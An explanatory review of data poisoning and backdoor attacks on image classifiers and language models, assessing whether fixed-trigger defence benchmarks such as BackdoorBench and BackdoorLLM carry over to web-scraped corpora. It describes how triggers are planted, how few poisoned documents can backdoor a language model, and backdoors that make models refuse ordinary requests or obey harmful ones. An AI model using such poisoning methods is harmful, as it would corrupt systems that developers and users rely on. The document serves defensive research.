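# Fixed-trigger benchmarks for data-poisoning defences, and whether their results carry over to web-scraped data

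## Data poisoning, backdoors and the main kinds of defence

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so someone who controls some of the examples can control some of the behaviour without access to the model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, where the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Data poisoning particularly worries developers who train on data scraped from the public web, because anyone can publish there.

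The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Its guide to attacks on machine learning sorts poisoning by aim. Availability attacks make the model worse for everyone, which routine testing usually reveals. Targeted attacks change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks change its behaviour when an input contains a hidden trigger, and most work on defences concerns these. The documented attacks outside the laboratory are cruder. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and around the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Both systems kept learning from the public after release.

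### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), an attacker pastes a small red square onto a small fraction of the training images and relabels those images "dog". The trained model still recognises a photograph of a horse, but if the red square is added to that photograph, the model labels it "dog", as it does nearly any other picture with the square. A 2017 paper introduced this patch attack under the name BadNets.

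The text version works the same way. Fendley and colleagues report that in early attacks on language models, the attacker inserted a rare string such as "cf" into some training sentences and changed their labels. A classifier trained on these sentences works normally unless the input contains "cf", in which case it gives the attacker's answer. Models that generate text can also carry backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that write coherently until a trigger phrase appears and then produce gibberish. Testing any of these models on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor.

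The red square and "cf" are fixed-pattern triggers, meaning that the cue is the same, or made by the same rule, in every poisoned sample. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguishes static triggers, which never change, from dynamic ones, which vary with the image. A dynamic trigger can still count as a fixed pattern if one rule generates all its variants, as when a slight warping bends each picture differently.

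An ordinary-content trigger is a cue that also occurs in normal data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that everyday objects that already appear together in public image collections, such as a pencil on a table, can serve as triggers once someone relabels the pictures. For text, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a rare string, which an attacker has to insert into the model's input, with a kind of file path that may occur on the victim's own machine, so that the victim can supply the trigger.

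A natural backdoor is a cue that controls a model's output although nobody is known to have planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a tennis ball. Adding one to an unrelated picture can make an ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Natural backdoors affect a model in the same way as planted triggers, such as a hat, which is a problem for any defence that relies on telling the two apart.

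Diffuse poisoning spreads the poison over many samples that each look ordinary and share no visible marker. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on short, correct-looking answers to everyday requests, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition of a software term. None of the answers openly praised the United Kingdom, yet the trained models named it as a favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers did. Every training sample in the main experiments was poisoned, so the results show that this kind of poison exists but not how well it works when it makes up a small fraction of a web corpus. The bias needs no trigger, although Draganov and colleagues also built a version that has one.

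### Labels, amounts and scores

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples to the target label, as when a picture of a horse with a red square is labelled "dog". In clean-label poisoning, the labels remain correct, as when pictures of cats in hats are labelled "cat", so a person checking the labels finds no mistake. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic because attackers often control the content but not the labels. For example, a person who uploads a file to a malware scanner does not choose how it is labelled. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones. The distinction applies only loosely to the raw text on which language models first train, because that text has no separate labels.

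In a dataset of N training samples, M of them poisoned, the poison count is M and the poisoning rate is M/N. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% means 500 images. In web-scale training data, a similar number of samples is a much smaller share. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), into the training data of models of several sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, and the backdoor worked in both. For that attack, success depended on the count rather than the rate. Draganov and colleagues, however, found that the strength of their diffuse poison depended on its share of the data. Knowing that a defence was tested at a 1% rate is therefore not enough to judge how hard the test was, because that also depends on the attack.

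The trained model is scored on attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, and on clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A good defence pushes the ASR towards zero and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large public benchmark of attacks and defences, also reports how often the model classifies inputs with the trigger correctly, because a repaired model may stop labelling a horse as a dog, the attacker's choice, but label it as a truck instead.

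A tester needs the trigger to compute an attack success rate (ASR). With diffuse poison, the tester instead needs to know the attacker's purpose in order to know which question to ask. Draganov and colleagues, who had chosen the target themselves, asked their models 50 variants of a question about favourites and counted how often the answer was that target.

Detectors sort the training data itself, and are scored on their true positive rate (the share of poisoned samples they flag) and false positive rate (the share of clean samples they flag). The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% across up to twelve attacks on each of three image datasets.

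The same error rates can have very different consequences at different scales. Suppose a detector catches 99.5% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, it flags about 498 of them along with 990 clean ones, so about a third of the flagged images are poisoned. In a corpus of 100 million documents containing 250 poisoned ones, it would catch 249 and flag two million clean documents, roughly 8,000 for each poisoned one. A developer might well be willing to discard 2% of a web scrape, but nobody could read two million documents to find out what the attacker was doing. This calculation also assumes that the detector keeps its benchmark rates on such a corpus, where no one has measured them.

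### Where a defence can act

Researchers usually sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defences work on the trained model and 33% change the training process. Under 5% act purely before training, even counting hybrid methods.

Many filters need a trained model before they can screen a dataset, although the screening could be done once for everyone who later uses the data. Yang and colleagues train a classifier on the suspect dataset, including any poisoned images, and use its internal activations as a description of each image. They then take a trusted set of 30 clean images per class and find the weighted mixture of same-class trusted images that best reproduces each suspect image's description. Subtracting this mixture leaves a residual, the part of the description that the trusted images do not account for.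 An unusual but unpoisoned image also leaves a large residual, so the method looks within each class for many residuals that point the same way. It picks out classes where this shared shift is abnormally strong and flags the images that lie far along it.

A trigger common to hundreds of images tends to produce a shared shift, but poison without a common marker may not. The comparison between classes also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, which Yang and colleagues state as part of their setting.

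Some text filters do not require training a model on the suspect data. Draganov and colleagues tried one that compares word frequencies with those of a reference dataset, and another that asks a language model to look for suspicious themes. The first does need a trusted reference dataset.

Defences that change the training require control of the whole run. Some track how quickly the model fits each sample, because a strong trigger is often easier to learn than the ordinary content of a picture, and then withhold or unlearn the suspect samples. Others split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote, so that a few poisoned samples can affect only a few of the votes. NIST classes the voting schemes as certified defences, meaning that they come with a mathematical guarantee up to some number of poisoned samples. These schemes require training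 several models, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the number of poisoned samples covered is limited if accuracy is to stay competitive.

After training, the defender inspects or repairs the model. Neural Cleanse, a well-known inspection method, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that would push inputs of every kind into one class. According to NIST, methods of this type assume a trigger at a fixed location. Repair means removing the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor or training the model further on clean samples; the fine-tuning defences that Wu and colleagues tested had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists access to the model's weights and a small clean dataset as the requirements at this stage. One inspection method needs much more, because it trains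 a classifier to recognise backdoored models and its users must first train thousands of models as examples. But an auditor can question a chatbot without access to its weights. Wu and colleagues add a further stage, in which a defence tries to reject or correct suspicious inputs while the model is in use.

The boundaries between these kinds of defence are loose. Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method, looks for outliers in a model's internal representation of the training data. NIST classifies it as data screening, Abad and colleagues as an in-training defence, and Wu and colleagues as a post-training one. The small share of pre-training defences in the survey may partly reflect such choices.

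The most common requirement is trusted clean data, which is hard to get from a web scrape. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) states that the success of early-stage defences depends strongly on access to the training data, trusted validation sets and a model's intermediate activations. For CIFAR-10, thirty clean images per class is 300 images, which one person can check in an afternoon. A scraped text corpus has no classes, and it is unclear what a representative clean sample of the web would contain or who would vouch for it.

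### What it would mean for a score to carry over

NIST observes that most defences against backdoors were designed for one type of image classifier and for "backdoors with fixed trigger patterns". Their scores may or may not carry over, that is, hold at least roughly for a different kind of poison or in a different corpus.

A benchmark score might predict the level of protection, so that a filter that catches 99% of red squares also catches about 99% of the poisoned examples in scraped data. It might predict only the ranking, so that every defence does worse on scraped data but the best one on the benchmark is still the best, and a developer can use the leaderboard to choose. Or it might predict neither, in which case the leaderboard wouldn't help a developer choose a defence.

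Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Image classifiers scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed largely the same. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use this case to work out when benchmark results support conclusions about other data. A score extends to fresh data from the same source if the test data are independent of the models and contain enough samples, drawn independently from one distribution. Extending it to other datasets requires further evidence that performance stays stable as the data and the task change. For ImageNet, that evidence supports conclusions about rankings but mostly not about absolute scores.

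There is less reason to expect benchmark results to carry over for poisoning defences than for image classifiers, because the pictures in a new test set are not designed to defeat the model. A poisoner may be an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the poison with it in mind. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack that beats outlier detectors by violating the assumption those detectors depend on. Even the ranking of defences may not hold against an adaptive attacker, since the top-ranked defence is the obvious one to design around.

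Running the defences on a real scrape would be the direct test, but only some of the metrics defined above can be measured there. Clean accuracy is easy to measure on any model. The false positive rate can also be estimated, because if nearly all of the corpus is clean, it is close to the share of the corpus that the detector flags. But the true positive rate requires a list of the poisoned items, which nobody has for a real scrape, and the ASR requires a trigger or a purpose that only the attacker knows. If a detector flags nothing, the corpus may be clean, or the detector may have missed every poisoned item. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reported near-perfect detection of triggers that the researchers had planted. The researchers then found an unintentional backdoor in web-crawled data, but they had no list of the poisoned items in that data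 to show what else the detector had missed.

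## How fixed-trigger benchmarks are built and scored

In a fixed-trigger benchmark, the testers poison the data themselves, so they know the trigger and have a list of the poisoned items. They take a clean dataset and choose a trigger, a target label and a poisoning rate. A program picks training samples, usually at random, adds the trigger to each and, in a dirty-label attack, changes the label to the target. The testers train a model on the altered dataset and apply the defence. They then measure how much of the backdoor remains and how much the defence reduced the model's accuracy.

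CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the program stamps a patch on 5,000 training images and relabels them, say as "aeroplane". To measure the ASR, the testers stamp the same patch on the 9,000 test images that don't show aeroplanes. They leave out the other 1,000 because the model should label those "aeroplane" anyway. If the model labels 8,550 of the 9,000 "aeroplane", the ASR is 95%. They measure clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images without the patch. The testers take both measurements before and after the defence. If the defence is a detector, they compare the training images it flags with the list of 5,000 poisoned images.

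The measured ASR depends on testing with the right trigger. Wu and colleagues, who run BackdoorBench, trained CIFAR-10 models with a patch in one position and tested them with the patch in another. A model trained with the patch at the top left also responded to it at the top right, but not in either bottom corner. A tester who tried only a bottom corner would have measured a low ASR on a backdoored model.

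### The standard triggers

In 2020 Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, described image triggers with one formula. Inside the area that the trigger covers, a pixel with value x becomes

x′ = (1 − α)x + αp

where p is the trigger's value at that pixel and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger shows. Pixels outside the area keep their values.

In BadNets, the area is a small patch and α is 1, so the patch hides what is underneath. Blended covers the whole image with a second, faint picture. With α at 0.2, a setting that Wu and colleagues use, each pixel is 80% original and 20% trigger. SIG adds a faint wave-like signal across pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding anything visible, so p depends on the picture. Sample-specific attacks, such as SSBA and Input-Aware, generate a different pattern for every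 image, but their triggers still count as fixed patterns because one trained network generates them all.

Some defences rely on models learning poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for most of the cases they examined, but with BadNets the model learned the poisoned samples more slowly. They suspect this is because the random changes routinely made to training images disturb BadNets' small patch.

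BackdoorBench's software defines a data-poisoning trigger as a function that takes an image and returns an altered image. New triggers of this type are easy to add, but the definition doesn't cover triggers that are already in a photograph, such as a pencil lying on a table, or diffuse poisoning, which has no trigger to add to the test images.

The standard attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. Wu and colleagues classify 12 of the 20 attacks in BackdoorBench as requiring only changes to the data. In the other eight, including WaNet and Input-Aware, the attacker also controls the training. Someone who publishes poisoned pages on the web does not control the training, so a defence's score against those eight is more relevant to models downloaded from strangers than to scraped data.

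### Image suites and the amount of poison

Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo because researchers had been testing attacks and defences with different triggers, datasets and models, which made the results hard to compare. The platform included 12 attacks and 15 defences, mainly to study pre-trained models from untrusted suppliers. Many of the attacks reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% with a single-pixel trigger. Inspection methods that reconstruct a trigger often found one that only partly matched the planted trigger. Most defences failed against adaptive attackers, although combining different kinds, such as model inspection and input filtering, helped considerably.

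BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, is much larger. It includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, with published results for 11,492 attack-defence pairs. These results cover 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences, across four image datasets, four model architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended remained difficult on all four datasets. Most defences also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three simpler datasets. Scores therefore do not fully carry over even between attacks and datasets within the benchmark.

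A higher poisoning rate usually makes an undefended backdoor stronger, but it can also make the poison easier to find. ABL, for example, is a defence that sets aside the samples a model fits fastest and then makes the model unlearn them. Against a clean-label patch attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded at a 10% poisoning rate, where all 500 images it set aside were poisoned, but failed at 5%, where none were. A clean-label attack alters only pictures of the target class, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attacker altered every picture in the class at 10% and half of them at 5%.

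After fine-tuning on clean images, the remaining ASR similarly rose with the poisoning rate at first, then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues think this is because heavy poisoning leaves the model with a poorer fit to clean images, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. With several filtering defences, however, the remaining ASR mostly kept rising with the rate. The results at 10% therefore do not show, even roughly, how a defence will do at a low rate. The lowest rate in BackdoorBench, 0.1%, is 50 images on CIFAR-10, which is still about 600 times the share of poison that Souly and colleagues used in their largest language model.

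The rate is also a poor measure of the attacker's budget, meaning how much data the attacker can alter. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. With each attack in its original set-up, the success rate of one that aims to make the model misclassify a single chosen picture fell from 100% to 26%, while that of a clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack looks far stronger at a 1% rate therefore depends on the size of the dataset. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran all the attacks in one common set-up, success rates were mostly much lower and again followed no common trend.

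To estimate how much of a dataset an attacker could plausibly alter, the researchers also searched Google Images for the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results for each came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. Even an attacker who poisoned 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes would control only 0.01% of the data. The study did not consider an attacker who publishes through many sources, but it suggests that a rate of 10% across a whole dataset is far more than one website could achieve.

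Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark from this work that tests attacks rather than defences. It fixes the datasets, limits how much the attacker may change each image, and averages most results over 100 trials with randomly chosen targets. Earlier papers had often used only a few trials and training settings that favoured the attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added routine steps such as data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images), the success rate of the clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 1%. In their benchmark for models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time and the sixth succeeded 26% of the time. A defence can therefore look effective against an attack that would have failed anyway.

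Newer suites extend the same design to other kinds of data and models. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers images, text and audio, and can add noise and wrong labels like those in real datasets. In its experiments, these flaws had little effect on the attacks but did affect the defences, often making them work better. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which generate images.

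### BackdoorLLM and the problem of measuring text

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for language models that write free text. It has eight attacks, five of which poison the fine-tuning data. Their triggers are all fixed patterns: an invented word, a short phrase, a statement of the year, or a combination of these. The attacker's aims include making the model refuse ordinary requests and "jailbreaking" it, which means getting it to comply with harmful requests it should refuse.

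For jailbreaking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on 400 harmful requests that contained the trigger, each paired with a harmful answer, and 400 that did not, each paired with a safe answer. Including the untriggered requests teaches the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Half the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which makes this a very different test from finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a web corpus.

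A language model may comply with a harmful request even without a trigger, whereas an image classifier rarely labels a horse as an aeroplane without one. Li and colleagues therefore measured the attack success rate both with and without the trigger. One model, Mistral-7B, complied with about 84% of the harmful requests before any poisoning. After poisoning, it complied with 89% when the trigger was present and 58% when it was absent, averaged over the five attacks. The trigger therefore raised the poisoned model's compliance by 31 points. Measuring only with the trigger would have hidden this effect, because 89% is close to the rate before poisoning.

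They then tested seven defences, none of which screens the training data, on another model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The best defence against the refusal backdoors was CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes and cut the average ASR from 84% to 0.09%. CROW, which fine-tunes the model to make its internal layers behave more consistently, cut it to about 5%. But against the jailbreaking backdoors, the ASR was still 42% with CleanGen and 86% with CROW.

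The paper lists an average ASR of 96% for jailbreaking without a defence, but the figures behind that average are identical to its results for a different task, sentiment classification. Its jailbreaking result for the same model is 84%. Compared with 84%, CleanGen halved the ASR, and the other five defences in the table, including ordinary fine-tuning and pruning, had almost no effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that the refusal backdoor is easier to remove because its outputs are always much alike, while jailbroken answers vary with the request. Both tests used the same triggers and model, yet a high score against one planted behaviour did not predict protection against the other.

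### Combining removal and cost in one rating

BackdoorBench combines the fall in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy in one score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Suppose a defence cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90%. The falls are 0.90 and 0.02, so the rating is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. The maximum is 1, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

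The rating gives a percentage point of accuracy the same weight as a percentage point of ASR, which few users would accept. Suppose the attacker's target is "aeroplane" and a defence replaces the same backdoored model with one that labels every picture "frog". ASR falls from 95% to zero, and accuracy on ten equal classes falls from 92% to 10%. The rating is (0.95 − 0.82 + 1)/2, or about 0.57, which is higher than the 0.5 for leaving the model alone.

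Clean accuracy can also hide damage, because it is an average over all classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports repairing a backdoored model trained on CIFAR-100. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points. For a strong backdoor, those results would earn a nearly perfect rating. Yet accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. With 100 classes of equal size, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, and small gains in other classes easily cancel it.

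### The TARE audit of BackdoorBench

The cost of a defence also depends on how good the model was beforehand. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench came with a faulty training schedule, which made some defences appear to improve the model. (The benchmark had sixteen attacks in an earlier version and now has twenty.)

The error concerns the learning rate, which sets how much a model's weights change at each training step. Training usually ends with a low rate so that the model can settle. For most attacks, BackdoorBench lowers the rate gradually over 100 epochs, or passes through the data. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the first reduction is set for epoch 100, when training is already over, so the rate never falls. BackdoorBench's developers kept these settings from the original versions of the attacks, which trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs,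 but shortened the runs.

This left the models undertrained. On the public leaderboard, at poisoning rates up to 5%, the models for these three attacks had the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A defence that fine-tunes one of these models gives it some of the training it missed, so the leaderboard shows a gain in accuracy where a properly trained model would have shown a small loss or no clear change.

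To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues trained a control model, or twin, in the same way but without the poison, and applied the same defence to it. A twin has no backdoor to remove, so any change in its accuracy comes from the defence itself. They call this change the tare, after the weight of an empty container. In practice, most twins were trained with up to ten poisoned images, because the software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. Xu and colleagues used only twins with an ASR below 5%, and found that twins with no poisoned images gave results within 0.35 points of the others.

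They then swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets. Three defences based on fine-tuning or pruning raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points with WaNet's faulty schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the normal one. For BadNets, whose original schedule was normal, the swap changed an average loss of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08. Accuracy changed in the direction expected from the schedule in 131 of 132 combinations of defence and training run. The apparent benefit therefore came from the schedule rather than from removing a backdoor.

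Testing a defence on properly trained twin models, which have no backdoor to remove, measures how much accuracy the defence itself takes away. The table gives the results of Xu and colleagues for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percentage points of clean accuracy lost, with a minus sign for a gain.

| Defence | What it does | Loss, poisoned model | Loss, twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
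| NAD | Trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a trigger and repairs the model if it finds one | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | Removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | Unlearns misleading inputs that the original and repaired models share | 1.39 | 2.70 |
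| I-BAU | Finds changes that mislead the model on many inputs, then unlearns them | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | Unlearns the samples that the model fits fastest | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth, ABL, ruined it. Some defences lowered the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned model's, partly because the twin started about two points higher and several defences bring any model to roughly the same final accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore report the two losses side by side and do not subtract one from the other.

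The ANP figures depend on information that a real defender would lack. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the ASR on the test set, which can't be measured without the trigger. When Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without using the ASR, the loss for the twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The twin's accuracy loss may be the more useful figure for someone with a scraped corpus. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected accuracy loss from the defence is (1 − p) times the loss for a clean model plus p times the loss for a poisoned one. Benchmarks report only the loss for a poisoned model, as if p were 1. If a developer thinks a backdoor is unlikely, the expected loss is close to that of a clean model, which for ABL would be a third of the model's accuracy.

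The faulty schedule had a limited effect on published conclusions. It did not change how defences ranked against a given attack, because they all start from the same model. The effectiveness rating also counts accuracy gains as zero, which hides the false gains. But Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two that relied on the false gains to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy. When they reran those two defences, TSBD and CGD, both raised the accuracy of undertrained models and lowered that of their properly trained twins.

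This error affected how the defences' downsides were measured, and Xu and colleagues point out that correcting it does not show whether the defences remove backdoors. Their separate results on removal are discouraging for some defences. With a normal training schedule and a 10% poisoning rate, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each reduced the ASR for BadNets to 5% or less in all 11 runs. Under the same conditions, these defences succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts against Blended and three other fixed-pattern triggers. Even against BadNets, they succeeded in only 15 of 33 attempts when Xu and colleagues trained the models with the faulty schedule. For these defences, success against one fixed trigger did not carry over to other fixed triggers, or reliably to the same trigger in a model trained differently.

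A low ASR may not last either. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which other researchers quickly restored or reactivated backdoors that a defence had suppressed.

### The case for fixed-trigger benchmarks

Researchers still use these benchmarks partly because other researchers do. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a new attack, uses CIFAR-10 as its main dataset because most existing defences support it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a new defence on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset against ten attacks, including BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG. Reusing the same tests lets researchers compare new defences with old ones, but it also encourages them to design defences for the triggers in those tests.

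There are also better reasons to plant the poison. It gives testers a list of the poisoned items, which a real scrape lacks, and lets them run controlled experiments that change only the poisoning rate or the trigger. One such experiment showed that ABL works at 10% poisoning but fails at 5%. Testers could not have learned this from a scrape with unknown contents.

Public code and data also let other people find mistakes. Xu and colleagues could trace the false gains to a few lines of settings because BackdoorBench's developers had published them. Testing attacks under the same conditions can also expose exaggerated claims. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, attacks that had looked powerful in their own papers mostly failed in a shared test. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on models that several organisations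 train jointly were less successful in a common benchmark than in the original papers.

Finally, a benchmark can serve as a minimum test. An attacker can use a simple patch or a rare word, so a defence meant for general use should at least stop those. A developer has good reason to doubt one that fails. Passing against BadNets means little, since most defences do. The test also needs a realistic amount of poison. A voting scheme with a guarantee against a few dozen poisoned samples could fail a test with 5,000 and still be useful against an attacker who can place only a few dozen.

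## Published evaluations, and what happens when they are repeated under other conditions

For a defence's benchmark score to carry over to scraped data, it should at least hold up when the test changes, for example to a different dataset, model or planted trigger. Most papers that introduce a defence test it under too narrow a range of conditions to give much evidence of this. Abad and colleagues recorded those conditions in a survey of 183 papers, then tested about 15 of the defences under a wider range.

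### What the papers tested

The survey covers papers from nine leading AI and security conferences from 2018 to 2025. A typical paper tests its defence on three datasets, one to three kinds of model and at most five attacks. Over 73% of the papers use CIFAR-10 or MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits). The survey's conclusion says that 73% use only those two, which seems inconsistent with three datasets being typical. About 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks are BadNets and Blended, both from 2017.

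Many papers also leave out figures readers need. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Around 5% report how long the defence takes to run. Nine of the 183 report how stealthy the attack is, for instance how closely the poisoned images resemble clean ones.

Abad and colleagues count about 58% of papers as considering an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This contradicts their introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. The count is more reliable than that statement, although it does not show how hard each paper's adaptive attacker tried.

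### Changing the trigger

Abad and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no poison. Every defence used the default settings in its published code. In all, 2,798 runs finished, after more than 170 days of computing time.

The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a pattern computed to mislead image classifiers. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger is harder to see than a patch, but it still counts as a fixed pattern because a single procedure generates it.

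On CIFAR-100, BadNets succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, averaged over the four kinds of model. Two defences, NAD and the newer PDB, cut the ASR to 1% or less for patches and similar triggers. PDB does this by planting the defender's own backdoor to suppress the attacker's. But both defences left clean accuracy between 60% and 70%, compared with about 80% for unpoisoned, undefended models.

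Narcissus succeeded 69% of the time without a defence, and no defence brought that rate close to zero without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. AIBD and Meta-Sift lowered it most, but clean accuracy fell below 10%. The best compromise was the defence from *Trap and Replace* (2022), which tries to confine the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. It cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds, to 22%, but also cut the model's accuracy by about a third, to 53%.

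Detectors that inspect a trained model showed a similar gap. They found backdoors from BadNets and AdvDoor in several kinds of model but missed those from Narcissus. However, patch triggers like the one in BadNets are not always easy to defend against. Compatibility Clustering, which groups samples to try to separate clean from poisoned data, left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8%.

### Changing the dataset

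Changing the dataset made an even larger difference. The table gives percentages averaged over attacks and models at a 1% poisoning rate. For comparison, the first row averages the undefended models over all poisoning rates. It leaves out AdvDoor and Narcissus on ImageNet-1K, because these attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time there even without a defence.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
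|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| NAD | 33 | 65 | 50 | 0.1 |
| PDB | 37 | 65 | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 18 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| I-BAU | 25 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Spectral Signatures | 64 | 58 | 85 | 16 |
| BadExpert | 74 | 82 | 57 | 77 |
| Meta-Sift | 23 | 12 | 0.2 | 71 |

The averages cover only runs that finished, so they do not all include the same models. That probably explains why BadExpert, which tries to recognise triggered inputs while the model is in use, appears to raise clean accuracy.

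An accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes is no better than guessing. NAD's attack success rate of 50% on ImageNet-1K probably means that the ruined models gave every picture the same label, and in about half the runs this label happened to be the attacker's target.

Only Meta-Sift kept ASR low and accuracy high on ImageNet-1K, and it did so on all four kinds of model. NAD, I-BAU and ABL left models that could hardly classify anything. Spectral Signatures left the backdoor in place and removed most of the models' accuracy. PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering did not finish within ten hours.

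The reason Meta-Sift escaped these problems is less clear, and Abad and colleagues do not explain it. Before training, Meta-Sift selects a subset of the data as clean. A model trained only on this subset should have a low ASR if the selection is good, but its accuracy depends on whether the subset is enough to learn the task. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, accuracy with Meta-Sift was only 12.6%, which suggests that the subset was too small. On unpoisoned ImageNet-1K data, accuracy was 70.9%, about the same as without a defence.

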